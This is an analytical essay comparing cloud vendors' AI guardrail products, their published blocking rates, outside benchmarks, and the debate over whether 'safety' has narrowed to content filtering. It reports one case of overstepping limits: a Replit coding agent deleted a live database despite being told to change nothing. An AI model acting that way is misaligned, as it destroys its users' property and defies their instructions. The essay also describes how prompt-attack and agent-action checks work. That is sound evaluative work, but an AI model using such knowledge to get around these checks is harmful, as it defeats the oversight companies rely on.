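Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets a developer write parts of the conversation in advance. In Colang, a small programming language Nvidia created for this purpose, a bank's developer might list several ways of asking for investment advice under one name. The developer then writes a flow in which the chatbot declines such requests and offers an appointment with an adviser.

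When a message arrives, the software looks for the most similar examples and uses a language model to match the message to a named intention. If that intention has a flow, the software follows it; otherwise, a language model can choose the next step. The developer can supply the exact words of the reply or let the model write them.

A flow gives the bank more control than a threshold does, because an employee can read it and know what the chatbot should do next. But the software has to recognise the customer's intention before it can follow the flow. If a customer asks whether gold "keeps its value", the question might not match the examples for investment advice, and the flow would never start. Amazon's Automated Reasoning has a similar weakness, because in both products a language model has to interpret ordinary speech before any fixed rule applies.

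### Five vendors' checks compared

The table groups the checks by purpose. A dash means the vendor's product description lists no such check. Google's row describes its Model Armor service as of 2025.

| Vendor | Content | Accuracy | Privacy | Attack | Agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct; the customer's forbidden topics and words | Comparison with source documents; logical rules | Personal data; the customer's own patterns | Jailbreaks, attempts to override instructions, attempts to extract them | Security threats in tool calls (preview); company rules on tool calls (preview) |
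| Microsoft | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; protected text and code | Comparison with source documents (preview, models only) | Personal data (preview) | Attacks by users; attacks hidden in documents | Task adherence (preview) |
| Google | Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | – | Sensitive data such as card numbers | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, malicious links | – |
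| IBM | Hate, abuse, profanity; social bias, violence and unethical behaviour (beta) | – | Personal data such as phone numbers | Jailbreaks (beta) | – |
| Nvidia | Unwanted language; topics the developer rules out | Comparison with source documents | Personal data | Jailbreaks | Limits on which outside programs the application may use |

All five vendors check for harmful content, personal data and attacks. Checks on accuracy and on agents' actions are less common, and several are still previews, which vendors release for testing before they commit to them.

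The vendors' groupings differ from the table's. Amazon's main manual classifies prompt attacks as harmful content, even though its example of one ends with a request for a pizza recipe. Microsoft's "protected material" means copyrighted text and published code, which can be inoffensive but still get the company that publishes it sued. IBM's beta filter checks for "evasiveness", an unjustified failure to engage, but customers can use it only on what users write, not on the model's replies.

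### Checks on what agents do

Filters that read only the user's question and the final answer can miss most of what an agent does. Suppose the bank's agent uses a tool to email a threat to a borrower, then tells the employee who gave it the job, "Message sent." The threat is in the tool call, not in the final answer. Microsoft therefore lets customers check both the tool call and the tool's response, which may contain instructions that an attacker has planted.

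Microsoft has also added a check called task adherence, which looks for mismatches between what the user wanted and what the agent is about to do. If a customer asks for a balance and the agent prepares a transfer, the action is wrong even though the tool call may contain no offensive language. Task adherence comes closer than a content filter to judging the whole system, but it still depends on how a model interprets the user's request.

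In Microsoft's system, an agent's own guardrail "fully overrides" the guardrail on the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, a company sets violence detection to High on a model, for the user's input and the final output. The company then builds an agent on that model and gives it a guardrail that sets violence detection to Low at the same two points and includes no violence check for tools. Only the agent's settings apply, even though the agent still uses the model.

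| Intervention point | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Scan at Low |
| Tool call | No check possible | No check set | No scan |
| Tool response | No check possible | No check set | No scan |
| Final output | High | Low | Scan at Low |

The threatening email would go out without a scan because nobody set a check on the agent's tools. The same would happen without the override, since Microsoft checks tool calls only for agents and the model's guardrail would not have read the email.

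The override does remove the model's protection at the input and output. In this example the company may lose nothing, since Low should flag more text than High. But if the model's guardrail blocks personal data and the agent's guardrail doesn't, the agent runs without that check. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, so a team that adds a guardrail to its agent for one extra check can end up with less protection than before.

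Some settings also have no effect on agents. A customer can add Microsoft's check against source documents to a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent, but the check will run only on models. Microsoft's system protects only agents built with Microsoft's own agent service, even if a company registers others with it.

Amazon took a different approach in June 2026 with an API that lets developers call individual checks at any step of an agent's work without first creating a guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A developer might check a web page fetched by a tool for prompt attacks, and an email the agent is about to send for personal data. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the service returns numbers between 0 and 1 and never blocks anything, so the developer's own code has to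 decide whether to stop, try again or ask a person. The category lists in AWS's *Concepts* show that this service checks for prompt attacks separately from the content filters, whereas the main product includes them in those filters.

A day later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced guardrails for its platform for running agents. They can check the inputs to every call to a tool, another agent or a model through the platform's gateway, and the outputs of every authorised action. These releases mostly applied existing checks in new places. Filters for hate, personal data or prompt attacks can now scan tool calls, but they still can't check whether an agent is paying the right person.

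Amazon's next addition took account of earlier turns in a conversation. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a news site's summary of an Amazon announcement on November 29, describes two checks that use the application's instructions and relevant parts of the session so far. One looks for prompt attacks spread over several messages or hidden in a tool's results. It should also raise fewer false alarms, for example when a programmer tells a coding agent to ignore generated files, which out of context can look like an attack. The other examines tool calls for connections to known malicious addresses, commands that might expose passwords, and actions that break a security principle given the earlier session. The preview is open only to Amazon-approved customers in two American regions, and AiSeek found no performance figures in the announcement.

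AWS Greenlight, a service that tests an agent's actions against a company's rules, followed a few days later. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents start with no access to tools or network addresses, and the company decides which to allow. A language model drafts the rules from the company's procedures and records. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between rules and for routes to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a rule, employees can see which past tool calls it would have blocked. The service enforces the approved rules outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change them.

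Greenlight tests specific actions, like AWS's old rules for cloud accounts. But a rule that allows transfers under £1,000 would also allow an agent to send £900 to the wrong person. Task adherence might catch that mistake, though with less certainty. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage auditing software, plans to use Greenlight to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision.

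### Who sets the rules, and who may switch them off

Cloud vendors choose the harm categories and let customers set the thresholds, but they differ on what happens if a customer does nothing. Microsoft gives each model a default guardrail, and an agent without its own guardrail uses its model's. The system covers all the models that Azure sells, but not the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper. Changing a guardrail requires a senior role in the customer's account, and turning off the harm filters requires Microsoft's approval as well.

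IBM also turns its filters on by default for models that work with natural language, which protects customers who never open the settings. But a developer who finds the filters annoying can disable them by setting the threshold to 1, without asking IBM.

AWS customers normally have to create a guardrail and attach it to each use of a model, so in a large company some teams may forget. AWS recommends attaching one when building an agent, to protect against prompt attacks.

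AWS has given central security teams ways to prevent that. Since April 2025, they can write an access rule that rejects any model request that does not name the required guardrail. Since April 2026, they can also apply a guardrail to every Bedrock model call across all the company's accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Developers at a company that uses these controls can no longer leave the checks out, but the company can still decide to have none.

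Customers don't fully control how the classifiers behave. AWS updates the models behind its checks from time to time, and the changes take effect automatically. Even if the bank's settings stay the same, a question that passed in March may fail in June, or the reverse. AWS advises customers to keep testing their guardrails, so the bank needs a set of test questions and someone assigned to run them.

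## What the published blocking rates measure

When AWS put its guardrail product on general sale in April 2024, it promised in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* that customers could block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than "some foundation models" (the large general-purpose models that customers rent) do on their own. A year later AWS advertised a figure of 88%, but that figure measured something different. A bank can't use either figure to work out how many abusive messages the filter will miss or how many ordinary customers it will turn away.

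### Amazon's 85% and 88%

The first figure is relative to what a model already refuses, but AWS didn't say which models it meant or how much they refused. Suppose a model refuses 20 out of 100 harmful requests. Read literally, blocking 85% more would mean blocking 37 in total. By July 2024, AWS's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) had changed the wording to "up to 85% of harmful content on top of the native protection". That could mean 85% of the 80 requests the model let through, which would bring the total to 88.

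Reporters left out the comparison. The journalist Anirban Ghoshal wrote at the launch that the product could "block up to 85% of harmful content", and TechRepublic's *AWS Summit* attributed a similar claim to an AWS executive that July. On this reading, 85 of the 100 requests are blocked in total, however many the model refuses by itself. The advertised 85% could therefore mean that 37, 85 or 88 of the 100 requests are blocked.

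AWS introduced the 88% figure in March 2025 with its image filters. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) said they would help customers block "up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images. That is at least a share of harmful content rather than a comparison with a baseline model. But the conclusion of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025) broadened the claim to "harmful or unwanted" content, and in April AWS wrote about detecting harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy".

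Unlike a blocking rate, accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a filter classifies correctly. If nine in ten items in a test are harmless, a filter that never blocks anything is 90% accurate.

The phrase "up to" weakens the claim further. Amazon's filters cover six categories, and customers can set the strength of each one separately for text and images. "Up to 88%" would be accurate if the filters reached 88% in just one category at the strictest setting, even if they did much worse in the others.

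None of these announcements names a test set, identifies who labelled it or gives the share of harmless content that the filters blocked. The labelling matters because people disagree about what is harmful. In a code sample from the image launch, AWS assumes the violence filter should block a request for a picture of "A gun". A military history museum would probably consider that block a mistake.

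Other AWS percentages have the same gaps. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) said the product would filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses when a model answers from documents or summarises them, but not how many correct answers it would also filter out. In 2026 the product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, still advertised the 88%, next to "up to 99% accuracy" for Automated Reasoning. The *Bedrock Guardrails* entry in Mozilla.ai's catalogue of guardrail software reads "No benchmark results recorded yet", though that may only mean that nobody has filled it in.

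### A million messages a day

Three rates describe a filter's performance much better than a single percentage:

- Recall is the number of harmful messages the filter catches, divided by all harmful messages.
- The false-positive rate is the number of harmless messages it blocks, divided by all harmless messages.
- Precision is the number of harmful messages it catches, divided by everything it blocks.

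Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter blocks 88% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. AWS publishes the 88% figure without a false-positive rate, so the 1% is an assumption. The filter would block 880 harmful messages, miss 120, and block 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 10,870 blocked messages would be harmful.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. In this table the filter stays the same and only the traffic changes.

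| Share of messages that are harmful | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 440,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 88,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,800 | 1,200 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | 12 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Many test sets are close to the top row, and a bank's customers are probably near the bottom. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) do a similar calculation for one malicious query in 10,000. Even if the filter caught every malicious query, it would block about 100 queries for each one it caught, which they think would make it unusable.

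Precision does fall like this in practice. *Baszta* (2026), a paper about a Polish-language safety filter, discusses an earlier comparison on real user traffic, where a few percent of messages were harmful. In that comparison, the filter Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.7%, and a small version of the filter Qwen3Guard had 11.4%. The paper's own test sets are 44% and 100% harmful. A filter that flags a lot of text can score well on sets like these, and on the second, false positives are impossible. *Baszta* warns that a ranking of filters from one kind of data doesn't carry over to the other.

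A false-positive rate of 1% also feels higher than that to customers, because the filter checks every message. If its errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a filter that scores text in 14 categories and reports how much more harmful content it catches when more false positives are allowed. With the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe requests, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful ones. At a limit of 10%, it caught 88.6%. A seller could truthfully advertise either figure for the same software. But if 999,000 of a million daily messages are safe, the 10% limit could mean up to 99,900 wrongly blocked messages a day instead of 49,950.

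AWS has published one pair of figures that allows a rough estimate of its filter's false-positive rate. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports that in the company's own tests, the newer Standard tier had a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% in the 14 most common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless messages that the filter lets through. If recall is 78% and balanced accuracy is 88%, the filter lets through about 98% of harmless messages, so its false-positive rate is about 2%.

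On the million-message chatbot, such a filter would catch 780 harmful messages, miss 220 and wrongly block 19,980, with a precision just under 4%. These figures are more useful than "up to 88%", though less impressive. The rates behind them come from an unnamed test set, and in the same post AWS claims to beat "competitors' options" by 33–49% in recall without naming the competitors.

### Tests by outside researchers

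Independent researchers publish their data and error rates, so their results are easier to interpret. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. They used four existing collections of text, each about half hateful. Two of the services were Amazon Comprehend, a general tool for analysing text, and Azure Content Moderator, the predecessor of Microsoft's current filters. The study therefore tested services related to the guardrail products but did not test the products themselves.

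The table shows results for two of the collections. Civil Comments contains long comments with open hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied prejudice, which often involve no slurs.

| Service | Open hate: missed | Open hate: harmless text flagged | Implied hate: missed | Implied hate: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
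| Google | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Google could have advertised that its service caught "up to 98% of hateful comments", but the service reached that rate by also flagging more than half of the harmless ones.

Amazon's service was the most accurate on both collections, but it missed 52% of the hateful texts in a third collection, ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written implied hate. AWS could have claimed to catch "up to 92%" if it had quoted only its result for Civil Comments.

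The averages also don't show differences between groups of people. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as evidence of hate, and wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming slurs. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. A bank could serve everyone equally politely and still have a chatbot that blocked some groups of customers far more often than others.

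Some of these errors came from thresholds. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, yet it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. But real traffic might be harder to classify. The researchers kept only the Civil Comments and ToxiGen texts on which every annotator agreed, while customers also send messages that reasonable people would label differently.

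Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 filters, including the cloud vendors' current products. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, such as finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with few safety restrictions write texts that broke each rule, and produced harmless texts on the same subjects.

Amazon's filter had a recall of 53% in finance, 33% in law and 80% in cybersecurity. Microsoft's had a recall of 0% in finance and no more than 13% in any field. The better of IBM's two open models had a recall of 86% in finance.

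Microsoft's zero is partly a result of the test, because a politely worded plan for insider trading falls outside the filter's four standard categories. The filter might still detect hate speech well. But it would give almost no help to a bank that bought it to stop financial misconduct, and the bank couldn't learn that from a high score for hate speech.

The comparison has several limitations. The test texts are machine-generated and may differ from what customers type, and the researchers' affiliations include Virtue AI, an AI security company. The paper first appeared in the month that AWS introduced its Standard tier, so Amazon's results may not apply to the newer filter. *Baszta* points out that mismatched categories can also distort scores in the other direction. If a filter flags a text for a breach of privacy and the test has no such category, the flag counts as a false positive even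 though the filter correctly applied its own policy.

### Filters and financial risks

Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, used messages from four exercises in which participants tried to make working financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators labeled 10,400 of these messages safe or unsafe, using categories such as financial advice, market abuse and disclosure of confidential information. At least three trained people voted on the label for most messages.

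The researchers ran four open filters on this material: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. With their default settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs. Their precision was 88% or more, but 57% of the inputs were unsafe. Precision would have been much lower on ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of inputs is unsafe.

The low recall is not surprising, since nobody had trained these filters on financial rules. The researchers added the missing categories to the filters' instructions, but this did not make up for the lack of training. ShieldGemma's recall rose from 10% to 35%, but it then flagged 33% of a separate set of ordinary business questions. Llama Guard 3's recall rose only from 22% to 23%, while its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%.

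The filters also did worse on harms they were built to catch. The study compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The developers of Llama Guard 3 had reported 0.94 on their own test data, but the model scored 0.34 on examples of violence, hate, weapons and similar subjects from the financial exercises. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. Gehrmann and colleagues concede that definitions of this category vary somewhat, but they don't think that explains most of the drop.

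Their false-positive results are uncertain because the test included only 649 ordinary business questions. Two filters flagged none of them, but by a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 649 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%. At that rate, a filter on a chatbot that receives a million messages a day would wrongly block more than 4,600 of them.

The study didn't test Amazon's forbidden topics feature, which might have caught some of the requests for financial advice. AWS tells customers to test the product themselves, with a labelled set of safe, harmful and borderline examples in each language they use. This is sensible advice, but following it with real traffic takes a lot of work. If one message in a thousand is harmful, employees would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones. AWS suggests that customers without labels ask a language model to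 judge the results, but the model may miss the same things as the filter.

### From blocked messages to prevented harm

If a filter has high recall and a low false-positive rate on a published test, a buyer can reasonably conclude that it recognises most of the kinds of text in that test. These rates do not measure how much harm the filter prevents. Recall counts every harmful message equally, so 120 missed messages could be 120 insults typed at a machine, or 119 insults and one reply that encourages a customer's suicide. Gehrmann and colleagues follow the OECD in treating risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences are, and a blocking rate measures neither. Attackers can also reword a message to evade a filter, so recall on ordinary test texts may overstate the filter's performance against them.

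If the people who labelled the test didn't count bad pension advice as harmful, letting it through doesn't lower a filter's published blocking rate.

Vendors reply that a filter doesn't have to catch everything. AWS's product page describes its guardrails as "an additional layer of safeguards" beyond the model's own, and Gehrmann and colleagues also see a role for filters in a "multi-layer" approach, where a flagged message can go to a human reviewer. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats each missed message as a disaster. Suppose the chatbot's model refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages, and the filter misses 12% of harmful messages. If the two fail independently, the filter misses only 12 of the 100 messages that the model doesn't refuse.

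The model and the filter may not fail independently. A message phrased so innocently that the model answers it may look innocent to the filter too. In the worst case, the 100 messages that the model fails to refuse are all among the 120 that the filter misses, so the filter blocks none of them. The number of messages that get past both could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the filter's recall alone doesn't determine it.

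The financial exercises suggest that filters and an application's other safeguards can miss many of the same unsafe answers. The participants' 5,898 unsafe inputs led to 772 unsafe outputs, partly because the applications had safeguards of their own, which supports using several layers of protection. But the four filters, on their default settings, caught only 1% to 12% of those outputs. That was a smaller share than they caught of the inputs, though the comparison is imperfect because the outputs contained a different mix of harms.

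Extra layers also don't help the 9,990 people whose harmless messages the filter blocks each day, and each new check can wrongly block more messages. To learn what a filter contributes, a bank would have to run the whole application with and without it, and count both the harmful answers it prevents and the legitimate questions it leaves unanswered.

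## Whether the framing reduces safety to content filtering

The narrowing claim is that companies have come to treat content filtering as all there is to safety. How convincing this is depends partly on what "safety" originally meant, and engineers, AI researchers and cloud vendors use the word differently.

### Three meanings of "safety"

The oldest meaning of safety is the one engineers use. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), a guide for committees writing about safety in technical standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A lift that could fall can still count as safe if the chance is small enough.

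*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) points out that someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and that the acceptable level varies by industry. It also depends on what a system is for. A chatbot that is safe as a guide to a bank's opening hours might be unsafe as a pension adviser.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems and can fail even when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably mistook vibrations from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines too early. The bank's chatbot could fail in a similar way. The model answers the question, the filter correctly finds no hate or violence, and the website displays the reply, but the customer still loses their savings.

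Many AI researchers use "safety" for two other concerns, alignment and the prevention of severe harm. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Severe harm could come from a system that escapes human control, for example. Fearnley and Habli cite a 2024 study that describes people in the field as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". These researchers would have little interest in a chatbot that gives bad pension advice, unless it had the correct information and concealed it.

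In cloud vendors' product documents, safety is mostly about text and images. AWS lists safety as one of eight dimensions of responsible AI and describes it as reducing harmful output and misuse. Fairness and truthfulness come under separate headings. Microsoft's filters grade the severity of the text, not its effect on the reader. In this sense, a reply is safe if it falls into none of the vendor's harm categories, regardless of who receives it or what they do next.

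### The argument and its first premise

The narrowing claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Guardrail products mainly address content.
2. Companies treat these products as their main safety measure.
3. Harms outside the products' categories therefore drop out of what companies call safety.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a bank could rely mostly on filters and still regard bad pension advice as an unsolved safety problem. The argument also needs a reason why people would narrow their idea of safety to what their tools can address.

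Premise 1 was close to true in 2023 and 2024, but it is harder to judge now. Amazon now sells checks on accuracy and on agents' actions, though such checks are still less common than content filters. But in March 2025, a customer who kept Azure's default settings got the four standard harm filters, whatever else Microsoft sold. Whether the premise still holds therefore depends on how many customers switch on the other checks. AWS would know this about its own customers from their bills, since it charges for the checks they use.

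One phrase in Microsoft's guidance supports the premise. Microsoft tells developers that much of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI, calls for teams to identify, measure and mitigate "potential content risks". The company's governance also covers other harms. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* classes a project as a "sensitive use" if it might directly lead to someone being denied a job, a loan, housing or healthcare. Such a project may need more guidance or controls, even if the system's wording is inoffensive. A developer who read only the product guidance would therefore have a narrower idea of Microsoft's rules than its staff do. This is the kind of narrowing the critics describe, though a single three-word phrase is weak evidence for it.

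### How much companies rely on the products

Andrew Burt, Nicholas Maietta and Luke Posniewski make the most direct case for premise 2 in their IAPP article. They explain why a busy engineering team would rely on filters. Making a model itself safe is extremely difficult, so the team takes a powerful general-purpose model and adds filters to catch bad outputs, and it can use the same filters for many applications. Burt and his coauthors think this makes sense for engineers but leaves the company exposed in court, because legal trouble usually comes from context, such as misleading advice or a decision with a biased effect.

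The explanation is plausible, but the article cites no survey or interviews and names no company that works this way. All three authors work for Luminos.AI, which sells software for assessing the legal risks of AI systems, so they benefit if readers decide that filters are not enough. They also define guardrails as filters comparable to content moderation on social media, which makes premise 1 true by definition.

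Their practical advice doesn't depend on any of this. They want legal teams to ask engineers which risks the filters leave out, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. They also warn that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, misses most problems that arise in ordinary use, as when the customer asks about gold.

Company filings give premise 2 little support. The guardrails that ICICI Bank described to investors were largely rules for its own staff, and Immuneering mentioned staff training alongside guardrails. Neither company presented a filter as its main protection. But companies write filings to show investors that they are careful, so filings are weak evidence of what an engineering team does in the week before a launch.

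Other evidence in Hunter's article is mixed. In one survey, about 30% of public company directors had used generative AI to summarise board papers, but only 6% said their board had a formal AI policy. Together with the PwC survey, in which only a third of businesses had governance in place for generative AI, this suggests that many companies start using the technology before they have thought about its risks. Such companies may be relying on the vendor's filters, or may have no safeguards at all. Hunter also cites a report in *Fortune* that chief information officers at Cisco, Workday and ServiceNow are watching their AI agents more closely and building in safeguards from the start, which suggests that these companies do more than buy a filter.

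Premise 2 may well describe many engineering teams. So far, the main testimony for it comes from people with something else to sell.

### How a tool can define a job

Two studies of AI developers suggest how a product could narrow people's idea of safety. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), by Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill, examined what work 27 AI ethics toolkits called for and who was expected to do it. The toolkits often urged developers to involve the people an AI system affects, but they mostly supported technical staff doing technical tasks and offered little help to an employee whose manager refused to delay a launch.

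A guardrail product could have a similar effect. Suppose the bank tells an engineer to make the chatbot safe. The engineer opens the vendor's settings and finds harm categories, thresholds, a list of forbidden words and a box for testing sample questions. The engineer can finish all of this in an afternoon and then truthfully report that every setting is in place. But no setting covers whether the chatbot should discuss pensions at all, or how a customer who acted on bad advice could get redress.

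David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many saw the tasks in responsible AI guidelines as outside their powers, their skills or their job. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modular software development, in which each team answers for its own piece. Responsibility can get lost between companies because someone who builds a component can say that its effects depend on the customer, while the customer can say that it came from experts.

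The bank's chatbot has at least three such parties. The model's developer trained it to refuse certain requests, the cloud vendor supplied the filter, and the bank chose the settings. Microsoft's guide to shared responsibility tries to prevent gaps by assigning duties to each layer. But an engineer who combines a well-trained model with a well-known filter might still reasonably assume that the developer or the vendor has considered pension advice.

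Neither study tested guardrail products, so together they show only how narrowing could happen. The products could also have the opposite effect, by giving even a narrow concept of AI safety to companies that had none. A small company may never have written down what its chatbot shouldn't do until it saw Amazon's form for forbidden topics, and a bank that fills in the form has to decide whether it wants to give investment advice.

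To test whether guardrail products lead companies to treat safety as content filtering, researchers could compare companies' risk documents from before and after they bought such a product. If the products have this effect, harms such as discrimination and bad advice should disappear from these companies' documents more often than from those of similar companies that didn't buy one.

### A deleted database

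In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database. Lemkin had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones.

Losing a database is a safety failure even by the engineers' strict definition, if company records count as property. A content filter would not have stopped it, since a command to delete a table contains nothing hateful or violent. In 2023 this would have been a strong example of how the framing reduces safety to content filtering. It is a weaker example now, because Microsoft's task adherence check and AWS Greenlight both examine what an agent is about to do.

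Greenlight also handles customers' omissions better than a content filter does. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes an AWS executive telling the company's partners that the service can "let your customers write agent rules in plain language". Customers will inevitably leave something out. A content filter lets through any harm that nobody thought to list. Greenlight denies access unless the customer allows it, so the agent can't reach the live database if nobody mentions it. The remaining danger is a rule that allows too much, such as one that lets the agent edit the live database and doesn't exclude deletion.

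### Polite discrimination and wrong polling hours

Discrimination in hiring is harder for guardrail products to catch. In 2018, Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that an experimental Amazon tool, which scored job applicants from one to five stars, had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. A filter for hateful text would not have caught the bias, because the tool's output was a star rating.

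A modern hiring assistant that writes letters to applicants would have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the assistant shortlists 300 of the men and 200 of the women. Women's success rate is two thirds of men's, and by a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, anything below four fifths suggests discrimination. All 2,000 letters may be courteous, and each of the 1,500 rejections may give a believable reason. The discrimination shows up only when someone compares the two groups, so a content filter that checks one text at a time would miss it. IBM's beta filter for social bias has the same limitation, because it looks for biased language.

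A chatbot can give wrong information about voting in polite language. If a company's chatbot says the polls close at 8 p.m. in a town where they close at 7, a voter who relies on that answer could arrive too late.

A content filter handles the statement "Polls close at 8 p.m." the same way whether or not it is true. A company could reduce errors like this by checking answers against source documents, but only if it supplied the current rules for every place its customers vote.

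Both kinds of harm still get attention. Employers are subject to discrimination law whatever their engineers call the problem, Microsoft treats hiring as a possible sensitive use, and AWS has separate headings for fairness and truthfulness. But the vendors' documents mostly don't call these harms failures of safety. The label could still matter inside a company, for instance if the safety team has a budget and the power to stop a launch, and nobody responsible for fairness has either.

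The two cases also expose a weakness in the critics' argument. Guide 51's definition of harm excludes a lost vote and most job rejections, because they injure nobody and damage no property. It covers the pension example only if savings count as property or the loss makes the customer ill. Anyone who uses these cases to show that industry has lost the engineering sense of safety is relying on a broader sense than most engineers have used.

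### The case that "safety" has widened

Fearnley and Habli think the concept has been growing. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that ideas about harm tend to expand in two directions. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It expanded downwards to include milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off ones, and outwards to new settings, such as offices and the internet.

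According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of "safety" has expanded in two directions since people began applying it to AI: outwards to cover unjust social structures and the possible extinction of humanity, and downwards to cover users' moods and emotional wellbeing. As an example of the outward expansion, a paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit counted bias and disruption to jobs among the societal harms by which to assess AI systems. They attribute the expansion mainly to the technology. A chatbot can make people emotionally dependent on it, unlike a conventional control system in a power station.

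Fearnley and Habli see benefits in expanding what safety covers. Companies may look for a wider range of harms, and have to explain more carefully which ones they mean. This could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. But a concept that covers everything is hard to apply. After the summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also repeat other researchers' warning about "safetywashing", in which a company presents general improvements in its models as progress on safety. They decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

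If they are right, the narrowing claim gets the history wrong, because industry can't have dropped discrimination and voting errors from a concept that used to exclude them. But their evidence comes mostly from researchers, governments and campaigning organisations, not from product manuals or the companies that buy the products. The meaning of "safety" could be narrowing in a bank's IT department even if summit declarations have broadened it.

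Content filters in guardrail products have helped to widen the list of harms treated as safety problems by adding mild ones. Amazon filters insults and IBM filters profanity, and few engineers before chatbots would have called a machine unsafe for being rude. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to include offensive language and sexual content because these may affect mental wellbeing.

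A vendor can add ten categories of harm to a filter and still offer customers only one remedy, which is to inspect a text and block it. The critics would have a better argument if they said that the remedy, rather than the list of harms, had narrowed. A safety case would require a bank, for example, to show with evidence that the risk of bad pension advice was acceptable for the people likely to ask for it, and a longer list of categories doesn't help the bank do that.

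### Amazon's two lists of harms

The cloud vendors can reply that guardrail products are only part of their safety work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for severe risks from a developer's most capable models. The twelve included Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, but not IBM, the fifth guardrail vendor compared earlier.

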